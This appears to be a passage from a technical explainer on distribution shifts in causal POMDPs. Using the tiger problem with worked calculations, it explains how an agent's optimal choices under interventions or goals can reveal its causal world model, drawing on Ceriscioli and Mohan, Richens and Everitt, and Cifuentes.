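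Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) treat a distribution shift as an intervention on one or more mechanisms in a causal POMDP. Their example is a delivery rover that learned to drive in a city with a mild climate and now works elsewhere, with different friction, visibility and mechanical stress. An ordinary POMDP planner may do worse in the new place but cannot identify which of these changed. A diagram with a separate node for each can represent the change by replacing one node's table and keeping the others.

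They describe a change to a variable X by a matrix. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that the value xᵢ, which the old mechanism would have produced, becomes xⱼ. Each row adds up to 1, and the new distribution is

P(X = xⱼ | pa_X; σ) = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ P(X = xᵢ | pa_X),

where σ stands for the shift. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes nothing.

Suppose the tiger problem's microphone deteriorates, so that it reports the tiger's side correctly 60% of the time instead of 85%. A matrix that switches the reported side with probability f gives an accuracy of 0.85(1 − f) + 0.15f. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives f = 0.25 / 0.7 = 5/14, or about 0.36. The same matrix keeps the reported side at 50–50 after a door is opened, as it should.

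If the same matrix applies wherever the tiger is, it can garble the sensor's output but cannot make the sensor more accurate, for example by raising its accuracy from 85% to 95%, because scrambling a sound adds no information about the tiger. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any two distributions, some matrix turns the first into the second, but the matrix in their proof may differ for each combination of the parents' values. Modeling a better microphone therefore requires one matrix for when the tiger is on the left and another for when it is on the right.

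### Two shifts with the same result

Seeing the new distribution may not be enough to identify the shift. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, someone alters a fair coin, which then lands heads three-quarters of the time. This would happen if the alteration kept every head and turned half of the tails into heads, but also if it turned half of the heads into tails and all of the tails into heads.

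The two alterations give different results when the original coin is not fair. If it would have landed heads 80% of the time, the first gives 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6.

In the tiger problem the same ambiguity could be dangerous. Replace heads and tails with left and right sounds, and apply each alteration to the microphone:

| Alteration | Left sound if the tiger is on the left | Left sound if the tiger is on the right |
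|---|---|---|
| Half of the right sounds become left | 0.925 | 0.575 |
| Half of the left sounds become right, all right sounds become left | 0.575 | 0.925 |

A left sound is weak evidence that the tiger is on the left under the first alteration, and that the tiger is on the right under the second. Because the tiger is equally likely to start on either side, each sequence of sounds is as likely under one alteration as under the other. The agent therefore cannot find out which alteration has happened by listening for longer. It would have to open a door and see the reward.

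Changes to different mechanisms can also produce the same observations. With the degraded microphone, two successive sounds agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. They would agree equally often if the microphone were still 85% accurate but the tiger switched sides with probability 0.46 after each listen. The agent hears only two sounds before its last decision, so a model that only predicts those sounds would be identical in the two cases. The policy of listening twice and opening a door if the sounds agree is worth −14.88 with the degraded microphone and −5.06 with the switching tiger, because the latest sound is more accurate in the second case. In a longer problem, a third sound would help distinguish the cases, because it would match the first with probability 0.52 if the microphone is degraded and about 0.50 if the tiger switches sides.

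### The degraded microphone

If the shift is known, one replaces the affected table and solves the problem as an ordinary POMDP. Ceriscioli and Mohan write V(b; σ) for the value from belief b under shift σ. Its equation is the usual one for a policy's value, with each transition probability replaced by its shifted version. Their model includes the sound in the state, so changing the microphone also changes a transition probability.

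With the microphone at 60%, an agent that has not noticed the change still listens twice and opens a door if the sounds agree:

| Sounds | Probability | Total reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.6² = 0.36 | 8 | 2.88 |
| One of each | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | −3 | −1.44 |
| Both wrong | 0.4² = 0.16 | −102 | −16.32 |

The products add up to −14.88. The agent expected 2.72.

A newly computed policy never opens a door. Two matching sounds now raise the belief only to 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69, so opening the safer door would then earn an average of 110 × 0.69 − 100, or about −24. Listening three times earns −3, which is 11.88 more than the old policy earns. At this accuracy, the agent would need to hear six more sounds from one side than the other before opening a door on the last step was better than listening.

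The loss comes from the agent's outdated belief. Its rule for the last step, to open a door when the belief exceeds 0.9, is still correct, but after two matching sounds its belief is 0.97 when it should be 0.69. If it updated its belief with the new accuracy and kept all its old rules for acting on beliefs, it would listen throughout and get −3. An evaluation of a policy under a shift therefore has to specify whether the agent knows about the shift.

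The diagram can make this explicit with the belief node Bₜ. Damage to the microphone changes the tables for the sounds but not the table for Bₜ, so the agent still computes its belief using the microphone's old accuracy. Telling the agent about the damage is a second intervention, which changes the table for Bₜ.

Repeating the calculation for each possible shift gives a policy for each one, which is what a policy oracle returns.

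### When the shift is unknown

An agent that knows only which shifts are possible can keep a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state and the shift. After action a and observation o, the update of Ceriscioli and Mohan is

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′; σ) b(s, σ) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here O(s′, o) is 1 if the new state includes the observation o and 0 otherwise. The formula applies Bayes' rule to every combination of state and shift, using that shift's transition probabilities.

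Suppose the microphone is equally likely to be intact (85%) or degraded (60%). The joint belief develops as follows if the agent hears the tiger on the left twice:

| | Intact, tiger left | Intact, tiger right | Degraded, tiger left | Degraded, tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one left sound | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After two left sounds | 0.571 | 0.018 | 0.285 | 0.126 |

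One sound doesn't change the probability that the microphone is intact, since the two "intact" entries still add up to 0.5. But it makes the microphone's condition correlated with the tiger's position. If the tiger is on the left, the microphone is intact with probability 0.425 / 0.725 = 0.59, and if the tiger is on the right, with probability 0.27. An agent that kept separate beliefs about the tiger and the microphone would lose this correlation and learn less about the microphone from a second left sound. Its probability that the microphone is intact would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 instead of the correct 0.59.

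After two left sounds, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.86, which is too low to justify opening a door. The agent should therefore listen at all three steps. With a fourth decision, it could listen three times first, and three sounds from the same side would raise the probability that the tiger is there to 0.92. Opening a door in that case and listening otherwise gives an expected total of −2.77, compared with −4 for always listening.

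The update keeps σ the same between steps, so it covers a microphone that was damaged before the start. A microphone that might fail partway through needs a state variable for its condition, with its own transition probabilities. The agent also has to include the true shift among its candidates, because the update can't raise the probability of a shift that started at zero.

### Why the value function keeps its shape

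Beliefs vary continuously, so a planner cannot list the best action for each one. POMDP algorithms avoid this problem by using a result that Smallwood and Sondik published in 1973. Over a finite horizon, the best achievable value is a *piecewise linear and convex* function of the belief. This means that the function's graph consists of flat pieces, and that the value at a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the average of their values, weighted in the same proportions.

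The reason is that the expected total of any fixed plan is a weighted average, with the belief as the weights. Three plans for the tiger problem have these totals:

| Plan | Intact, tiger left | Intact, tiger right | Degraded, tiger left | Degraded, tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen three times | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Listen twice, open a door if the sounds agree, otherwise listen | 2.72 | 2.72 | −14.88 | −14.88 |
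| Open the right door, then listen twice | 8 | −102 | 8 | −102 |

Each row is an *α-vector*. A plan's value for a given belief is the sum of its row's entries, each multiplied by the probability of its column. The value function is the highest of these sums over all plans. A planner can therefore store a finite list of α-vectors and look up the best one for its current belief.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function keeps this shape when the shift is unknown and the belief covers both state and shift. For n decisions to go,

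Vₙ(b) = maxᵢ Σₛ ∫ αᵢ(s, σ) b(s, σ) dσ.

Their proof works backwards from the last decision, where each αᵢ is the reward function for one action. At each earlier step, a new αᵢ combines an action's immediate reward with one of the existing functions for each possible observation. There are finitely many actions and observations, so the list of αᵢ stays finite, and a maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex.

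In the tiger problem, let w be the initial probability that the microphone is intact, with the tiger equally likely to be on either side. Listening twice and opening a door if the sounds agree is worth 2.72w − 14.88(1 − w), so the best total is

V(w) = max(−3, 17.6w − 14.88).

The two pieces meet at w = 0.675. An agent that is less confident in its microphone should listen throughout.

Convexity means that learning about the shift cannot hurt on average. At w = 0.5 the best total is −3. If the agent first learned whether the microphone was intact, it would get 2.72 half the time and −3 the other half. That averages −0.14, so the information is worth 2.86.

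Ceriscioli and Mohan cite work showing that general forms of ambiguity about the model's probabilities can destroy this shape. They avoid the problem by giving each candidate shift a probability, so a plan's value is still an average.

When there are finitely many candidate shifts, the theorem follows from the 1973 result, because adding the shift to the hidden state, as with the sensor of unknown accuracy earlier, makes the problem an ordinary POMDP. The theorem extends this to infinitely many candidate shifts, such as a microphone whose accuracy q could be anything from 0.6 to 0.85. The second plan in the table then has the α-function −88q² + 198q − 102, which is quadratic in q, but the plan's value is still linear in the probabilities that the agent assigns to values of q. If all values in the range are equally likely, the plan is worth −5.16 and the agent should listen throughout.

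Three coefficients describe that curve exactly. In larger problems, the α-functions may be harder to store, and standard algorithms, which work with finite vectors, would need a suitable representation or an approximation.

The list of plans can also grow very fast. The tiger problem has 3 plans with one decision, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and 14,348,907 with four. A planner can discard any plan that is not best for some belief, but the theorem does not limit how many remain. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so the method is still untested on a problem like the rover's.

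## Recovering the diagram from an agent's choices

In the tiger problem, the best policy depends on the microphone's accuracy. When the microphone is right 85% of the time, the agent listens twice and may then open a door, but at 60% the agent only listens. Someone who knows the rewards and sees how the policy changes can therefore infer something about the microphone's accuracy. With enough shifts in the environment, they can recover the diagram's arrows and probabilities from the agent's choices.

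A *policy oracle* represents the agent in this task. It takes a shift σ and returns the agent's policy π_σ(d | pa_D) for the shifted environment. The definition doesn't specify how the agent finds this policy. The agent could reason from a description of the shift or retrain after each shift.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses shifts built from *local interventions*. A local intervention replaces a variable's value x with f(x), where f ignores all other variables. For example, it could fix the sound at "left" or swap left and right. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with chosen probabilities. One can define these shifts without knowing the graph. By contrast, an intervention that made the tiger's position depend on the sound would create a loop if the sound already depended on the position.

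Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The diagram has one decision and one utility, and the utility function is known.
- The chance variables include every common cause of any two of them.
- No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment. This is called *domain dependence*.
- The decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the utility. Such a task is *unmediated*.

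For almost all probabilities and utilities, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions then determine the graph and the joint distribution over every ancestor of the utility, including those the agent never observes. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities or utilities. For example, if X changes only the variance of Y, and the utility is D + Y, then X never changes the expected utility, so the agent's choices cannot reveal X's effect on Y.

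Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To assess the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Records of tiger positions and sounds fit an arrow in either direction, as the loudspeaker example showed. If nothing else in the training data determines the direction, no training method can guarantee a good policy for every shift.

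The fourth condition excludes most sequential problems. In the tiger problem, D₃ affects only its own reward, but D₂ affects R₃ through the tiger's next position. Richens and Everitt expected that the condition could be dropped, since it mainly simplifies their proofs.

### How LearnCID finds a probability

Ceriscioli and Mohan drop the condition in their 2025 workshop paper. Their algorithm, LearnCID, starts from the list of nodes, the utility function, any arrows already known and an optimal policy oracle for one decision. It begins with the parents of the utility and works backwards. For each chance node X it does the following:

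1. Fix the other chance nodes, except those on a path from X to the utility, and let X follow its own mechanism. Call this intervention σ, and ask the oracle for the best decision, d₁.
2. Find an intervention σ′ that fixes the utility's parents so that a different decision, d₂, is best.
3. Apply σ with probability q and σ′ with probability 1 − q. Find the weight q* at which the best decision switches.
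4. Solve for the unknown probability of X.
5. Change the value of one fixed node Y and repeat. If the probability of X changes, Y is a parent of X.

If X affects the utility only through the agent's decision, the path leads to the decision instead. If X has more than two values, the algorithm merges all but one of them, so that each calculation has a single unknown.

In the paper's example, every variable is 0 or 1. The decision D affects B, and B may affect A. The utility is 1 if D = A and 0 otherwise. In reality, A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B = 0 and 0.1 when B = 1, but the observer doesn't know this.

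Let σ fix B at 0, for which the oracle returns D = 0, and let σ′ fix A at 1, which makes D = 1 best. In a mixture that applies σ with probability q and σ′ otherwise, A is 0 with probability 0.7q, so D = 0 earns 0.7q on average and D = 1 earns 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7. The observer sees only that the decision switches at q = 5/7. At that point A must be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the unknown probability p that A = 0 under σ satisfies p × 5/7 = 1/2, which gives p = 0.7.

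The general formula comes from the same balance. Let β(x) be the expected advantage of d₂ over d₁ when X = x, let x′ be the other value, and let Δ be the advantage of d₂ under σ′. At the switch the two decisions are equally good:

q* [p β(x) + (1 − p) β(x′)] + (1 − q*) Δ = 0.

Solving for p gives

p = [(1 − 1/q*) Δ − β(x′)] / [β(x) − β(x′)].

In the example Δ = 1, β(0) = −1 and β(1) = 1, so p = (−0.4 − 1) / (−2) = 0.7.

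With B fixed at 1, the best decision is D = 1, so σ′ fixes A at 0. The switch then comes at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, B is a parent of A. The task is mediated because D affects A through B, but fixing B blocks that path while the algorithm tests for A's parents.

To estimate q*, the algorithm draws random values of q and counts how often the oracle returns d₂. With 100 draws, the standard error in the example is about 0.045. Binary search would be much faster, because d₂ is optimal from q = 0 up to q* and not above it. Ten queries would locate q* to within 0.001.

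### Agents that are not quite optimal

Real agents make mistakes, and *regret* measures how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt call an oracle δ-optimal if its regret is at most δ under every shift. They prove that such an oracle still determines an approximate model, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

In the example, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The observer would then infer a probability between 0.67 and 0.74. If changing B moved the true probability only from 0.70 to 0.68, the observer could not tell the two probabilities apart and would leave out the arrow. The recovered graph may therefore lack weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

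Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. They tested the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered arrows and probabilities varied with the regret bound. These environments are tiny, and the observer already knows the variables and the utility.

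The workshop paper on LearnCID contains worked examples but no experiments. The conference version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), also demonstrates the algorithm in single-agent mediated tasks and in multi-agent environments.

### Two slices of the tiger problem

Ceriscioli and Mohan apply LearnCID to the two-slice graph that POMDPtoCID produces for a POMDP. In the graph for steps 2 and 3 of the tiger problem, D₃ is the decision, R₃ is the only utility, and D₂ is a chance node with a fixed, faithful policy.

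The same approach works with several agents. An oracle for one agent's decision is enough to recover the diagram, provided that the others follow fixed, faithful policies. Once the diagram is complete, one can also calculate the best policy for each of the other agents.

As a chance node, D₂ is open to intervention, so the observer can compare what happens after listening with what happens after opening a door. To recover the table for S₃, the observer fixes S₂, D₂ and both sounds, and lets the tiger move as usual. The fixed sounds are the same under σ and σ′, so they tell the agent nothing. The agent still needs a belief above 0.9 to open a door at D₃, so the switches are as follows:

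| S₂ | D₂ | Tiger's position under σ′ | Switch at q | Recovered probability that S₃ is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Listen | Right | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right | Listen | Left | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left | Open left | Left | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Right | Open left | Left | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5q + (1 − q). The agent opens the right door when this is above 0.9, which happens when q is below 0.2. The observer does not know the 0.5, so they write p in its place and solve 0.2p + 0.8 = 0.9, which gives p = 0.5.

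The first two rows differ, so there is an arrow from S₂ to S₃. The first and third differ, so there is also an arrow from D₂ to S₃. The last two rows are the same because the tiger's old position no longer affects S₃ once a door has been opened. The algorithm therefore has to try every combination of the fixed values before it rules out an arrow.

The sound affects R₃ only through the agent's decision, so the observer has to let the agent hear it. Suppose that with probability q the tiger is on the left, the agent has just listened and the microphone works normally. Otherwise the tiger is on the right and a loudspeaker plays a left sound. If the microphone is right with probability a, an agent that hears a left sound believes that the tiger is on the left with probability

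aq / (aq + 1 − q).

The agent opens the left door while the probability that the tiger is behind it is below 0.1, and listens once the probability is above 0.1. If the agent has just listened, it switches at q = 0.1156, which gives a = 0.85. If it has just opened a door, it switches at q = 0.1818, which gives a = 0.5. Since a depends on the agent's previous action, the diagram must have an arrow from D₂ to O₃.

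The tables for S₃ and O₃ give the transition and observation functions. Because the tiger problem has the same rules at every step, these tables also fill in the rest of the unrolled diagram. If the rules change over time, the observer generally needs either a separate oracle for each pair of steps or, if time is part of the state, an oracle that handles interventions on time.

### What the observer must already know

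LearnCID must be given a list of the variables. It can test whether the tiger's position affects the sound, but it cannot identify the tiger's position as a variable from raw microphone data. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is intractable in practice when interventions are limited. LearnCID also misses anything that does not affect the utility, such as the colour of the doors.

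The observer also needs to know the utility function, because each switch depends on both probabilities and rewards. Suppose the penalty for meeting the tiger is −50, but the observer assumes −100. The agent opens a door once it is 82% sure, so the switch in the third row of the table moves from 0.2 to 0.37. The observer would wrongly infer that the tiger returns to the left 73% of the time.

In this case the observer could catch the mistake. A mixture that puts the tiger on the left with probability q and on the right otherwise has no unknown probabilities, so the values of q at which the agent switches actions depend only on the rewards. Those values would be 0.18 and 0.82 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The requirement to know the utility is therefore less restrictive than it looks, at least when the observer can fix everything the utility depends on.

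The list must also include every common cause. Suppose half of all patients have a certain gene, and doctors give a drug only to them. The drug causes a rash, but only in people without the gene, so nobody gets one. An agent decides whether to stock an ointment and earns 1 if the choice matches whether a patient has a rash. If the gene is missing from the list, the recovery goes wrong:

- When everyone is forced to take the drug, the agent's choices show that half get a rash.
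- When nobody takes it, they show that no one does.
- Without any shift, they again show that no one does.

The observer correctly finds an arrow from the drug to the rash. But with no common cause in the diagram, the observer can explain the third result only by concluding that doctors never prescribe the drug, although half the patients take it. The observer's list must therefore include the gene, even if the gene is hidden from the agent.

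Cutting the slices for steps 2 and 3 out of a longer diagram can create the same problem, because variables at step 2 may share causes at step 1. This does not affect the tables for step 3, because the parents of the step 3 variables are all inside the two slices.

The requirement that costs most in a mediated task concerns the agent's own influence. LearnCID needs to know which chance nodes the decision affects directly, what else affects those nodes, and their probability tables. In the example with A and B, the observer must already know how D affects B. The oracle cannot supply this, as two versions of the example show:

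| How B behaves | Expected utility of D = 0 | Expected utility of D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B copies D | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B is a fair coin toss | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In both versions, D = 1 is better by 0.2. Local interventions on A and B change this difference by the same amount in both versions, so the oracle returns the same decisions for both under every mixture. The agent's choices therefore do not show whether the agent affects B.

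For a POMDP, the requirement applies only to effects within the same time step. D₃ has no such effects on the tiger or the sounds, so the observer needs no extra information. The observer can recover an action's effects on the next step by treating D₂ as a chance node, as above. If an action changed a variable before the reward in the same step, the observer would still need that table in advance.

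Finally, the oracle has to cover every mixture of local interventions and know which one is in force. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so adapting to an unknown shift requires at least the same knowledge. They are right about the knowledge required, but few agents may meet the oracle's standard. An agent that could learn about its microphone only by listening could not distinguish the two alterations in the previous section, which call for opposite doors, so it would do badly under at least one of them.

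Richens and Everitt think an agent that handles fewer shifts should still reveal part of the model. Retraining an agent from scratch for each shift could produce a complete oracle, but the knowledge would then lie in the training process and its environments together, and no single trained agent would need to contain the model.

The number of queries is also a problem. LearnCID's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, because it tries every combination of fixed values. If a state has ten binary parts, two slices contain 20 state variables, which have more than a million combinations of values.

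### Agents that plan ahead

The two-slice method needs an oracle that chooses Dₜ to maximise the reward at step t alone. An agent that maximises long-run reward meets this condition at its last decision, when no later rewards remain, but generally not before.

The tiger problem is an extreme case. With two decisions left, opening a door and then listening has the same expected total as listening and then opening the same door. Listening first also lets the agent change its mind after hearing the sound, so listening is optimal at D₂ whatever the agent believes about the tiger's position. If the agent settles ties by listening, no mixture of positions at step 2 makes it switch, and its choices at D₂ give no information about the probability of each position. An agent that cared only about R₂ would switch at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

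With a finite horizon, the observer can recover the diagram for the last step from the agent's last decision, then copy it to the earlier steps if the rules stay the same. This method doesn't work for an infinite problem because there is no last decision. An agent trained only on immediate rewards would be a suitable oracle, but it would not behave like the far-sighted agent the observer may want to study.

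Another option is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, as in the analysis of incentives, and the discounted total reward as the utility. Richens and Everitt mention this in a footnote as a way to represent an MDP. A far-sighted agent does maximise this utility, but the policy affects the total through the states, so their theorem does not apply.

LearnCID is also hard to apply to this diagram because it requires a direct arrow from the decision to the utility. If the actions have their own nodes, there is no such arrow, because the policy affects the total only through the actions. If the actions are folded into the policy node, the arrow exists, but the states become direct effects of the decision. The observer would then need to know the states' tables in advance, although the method is supposed to find them.

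### Recovering transitions from goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. It extends a 2025 theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel from fully observed environments and deterministic agents to partially observed environments and stochastic agents.

The environment has finitely many states and actions, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals instead of a reward function. An example is "reach state s, take action a there, and arrive in s′ at the next step". A goal can combine many such requirements in sequence or offer alternatives. An agent is δ-optimal if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

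To find the probability p of moving from s to s′ after action a, the observer has the agent choose between two goals for the next n times it takes a in s: that at most k of these end in s′, or that more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals. A good agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches is close to np. LearnCID also uses the point at which a choice switches.

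Suppose the agent will open the left door with the tiger behind it 100 more times. The observer asks it to bet on how many of those times the tiger ends up on the left again. The true probability is 0.5 each time. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" for k up to 49 and on "at most k" for k of 50 or more, so the observer estimates the probability as 49/100, or 0.49.

The theorem covers goals made of up to 2n + 1 steps and requires δ < 1/2. The estimate p̂ then satisfies

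|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.079 for n = 100 and 0.0065 for n = 10,000. The limit on δ is needed because an agent with δ = 1/2 could choose its side by tossing a coin, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

The bound is the same however little the agent observes, because the agent can act at random after placing its bet. It will eventually have taken action a in state s as often as the goal requires, and the chance of winning depends only on p. So even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must still know p to bet well, although it may never find out whether it has won.

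This works because the goals refer to hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if they referred to observations instead, an agent in that environment could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because acting at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem thus applies to an agent trained or built to pursue goals about states it can't observe, which is a strong assumption about a POMDP agent that learns only from its observations.

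The two approaches also recover different things. The success of Cifuentes's goals does not depend on the observation function, so we can infer from the agent's bets how the tiger moves, but not that the agent's hearing is 85% accurate, unless the sound is part of the state. By contrast, Richens and Everitt's results imply that the optimal policies for all shifts are enough to work out the best policy for any other utility over the recovered variables.

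Some arrows also remain undetermined when the agent's goals are about whole states. The office robot has a 0.3 chance of spilling its coffee when it leaves the hallway, and a spill gives it a 0.5 chance of losing its mail. The transition probabilities would be the same if the robot first lost its mail with probability 0.15, which always made it spill its coffee, and otherwise spilled its coffee with probability about 0.18. A lid on the cup would help save the mail in the first case but would not affect the mail in the second. The choices of an agent that acted well both with and without the lid could reveal which case was true, but the transition probabilities that Cifuentes recovers fit both.
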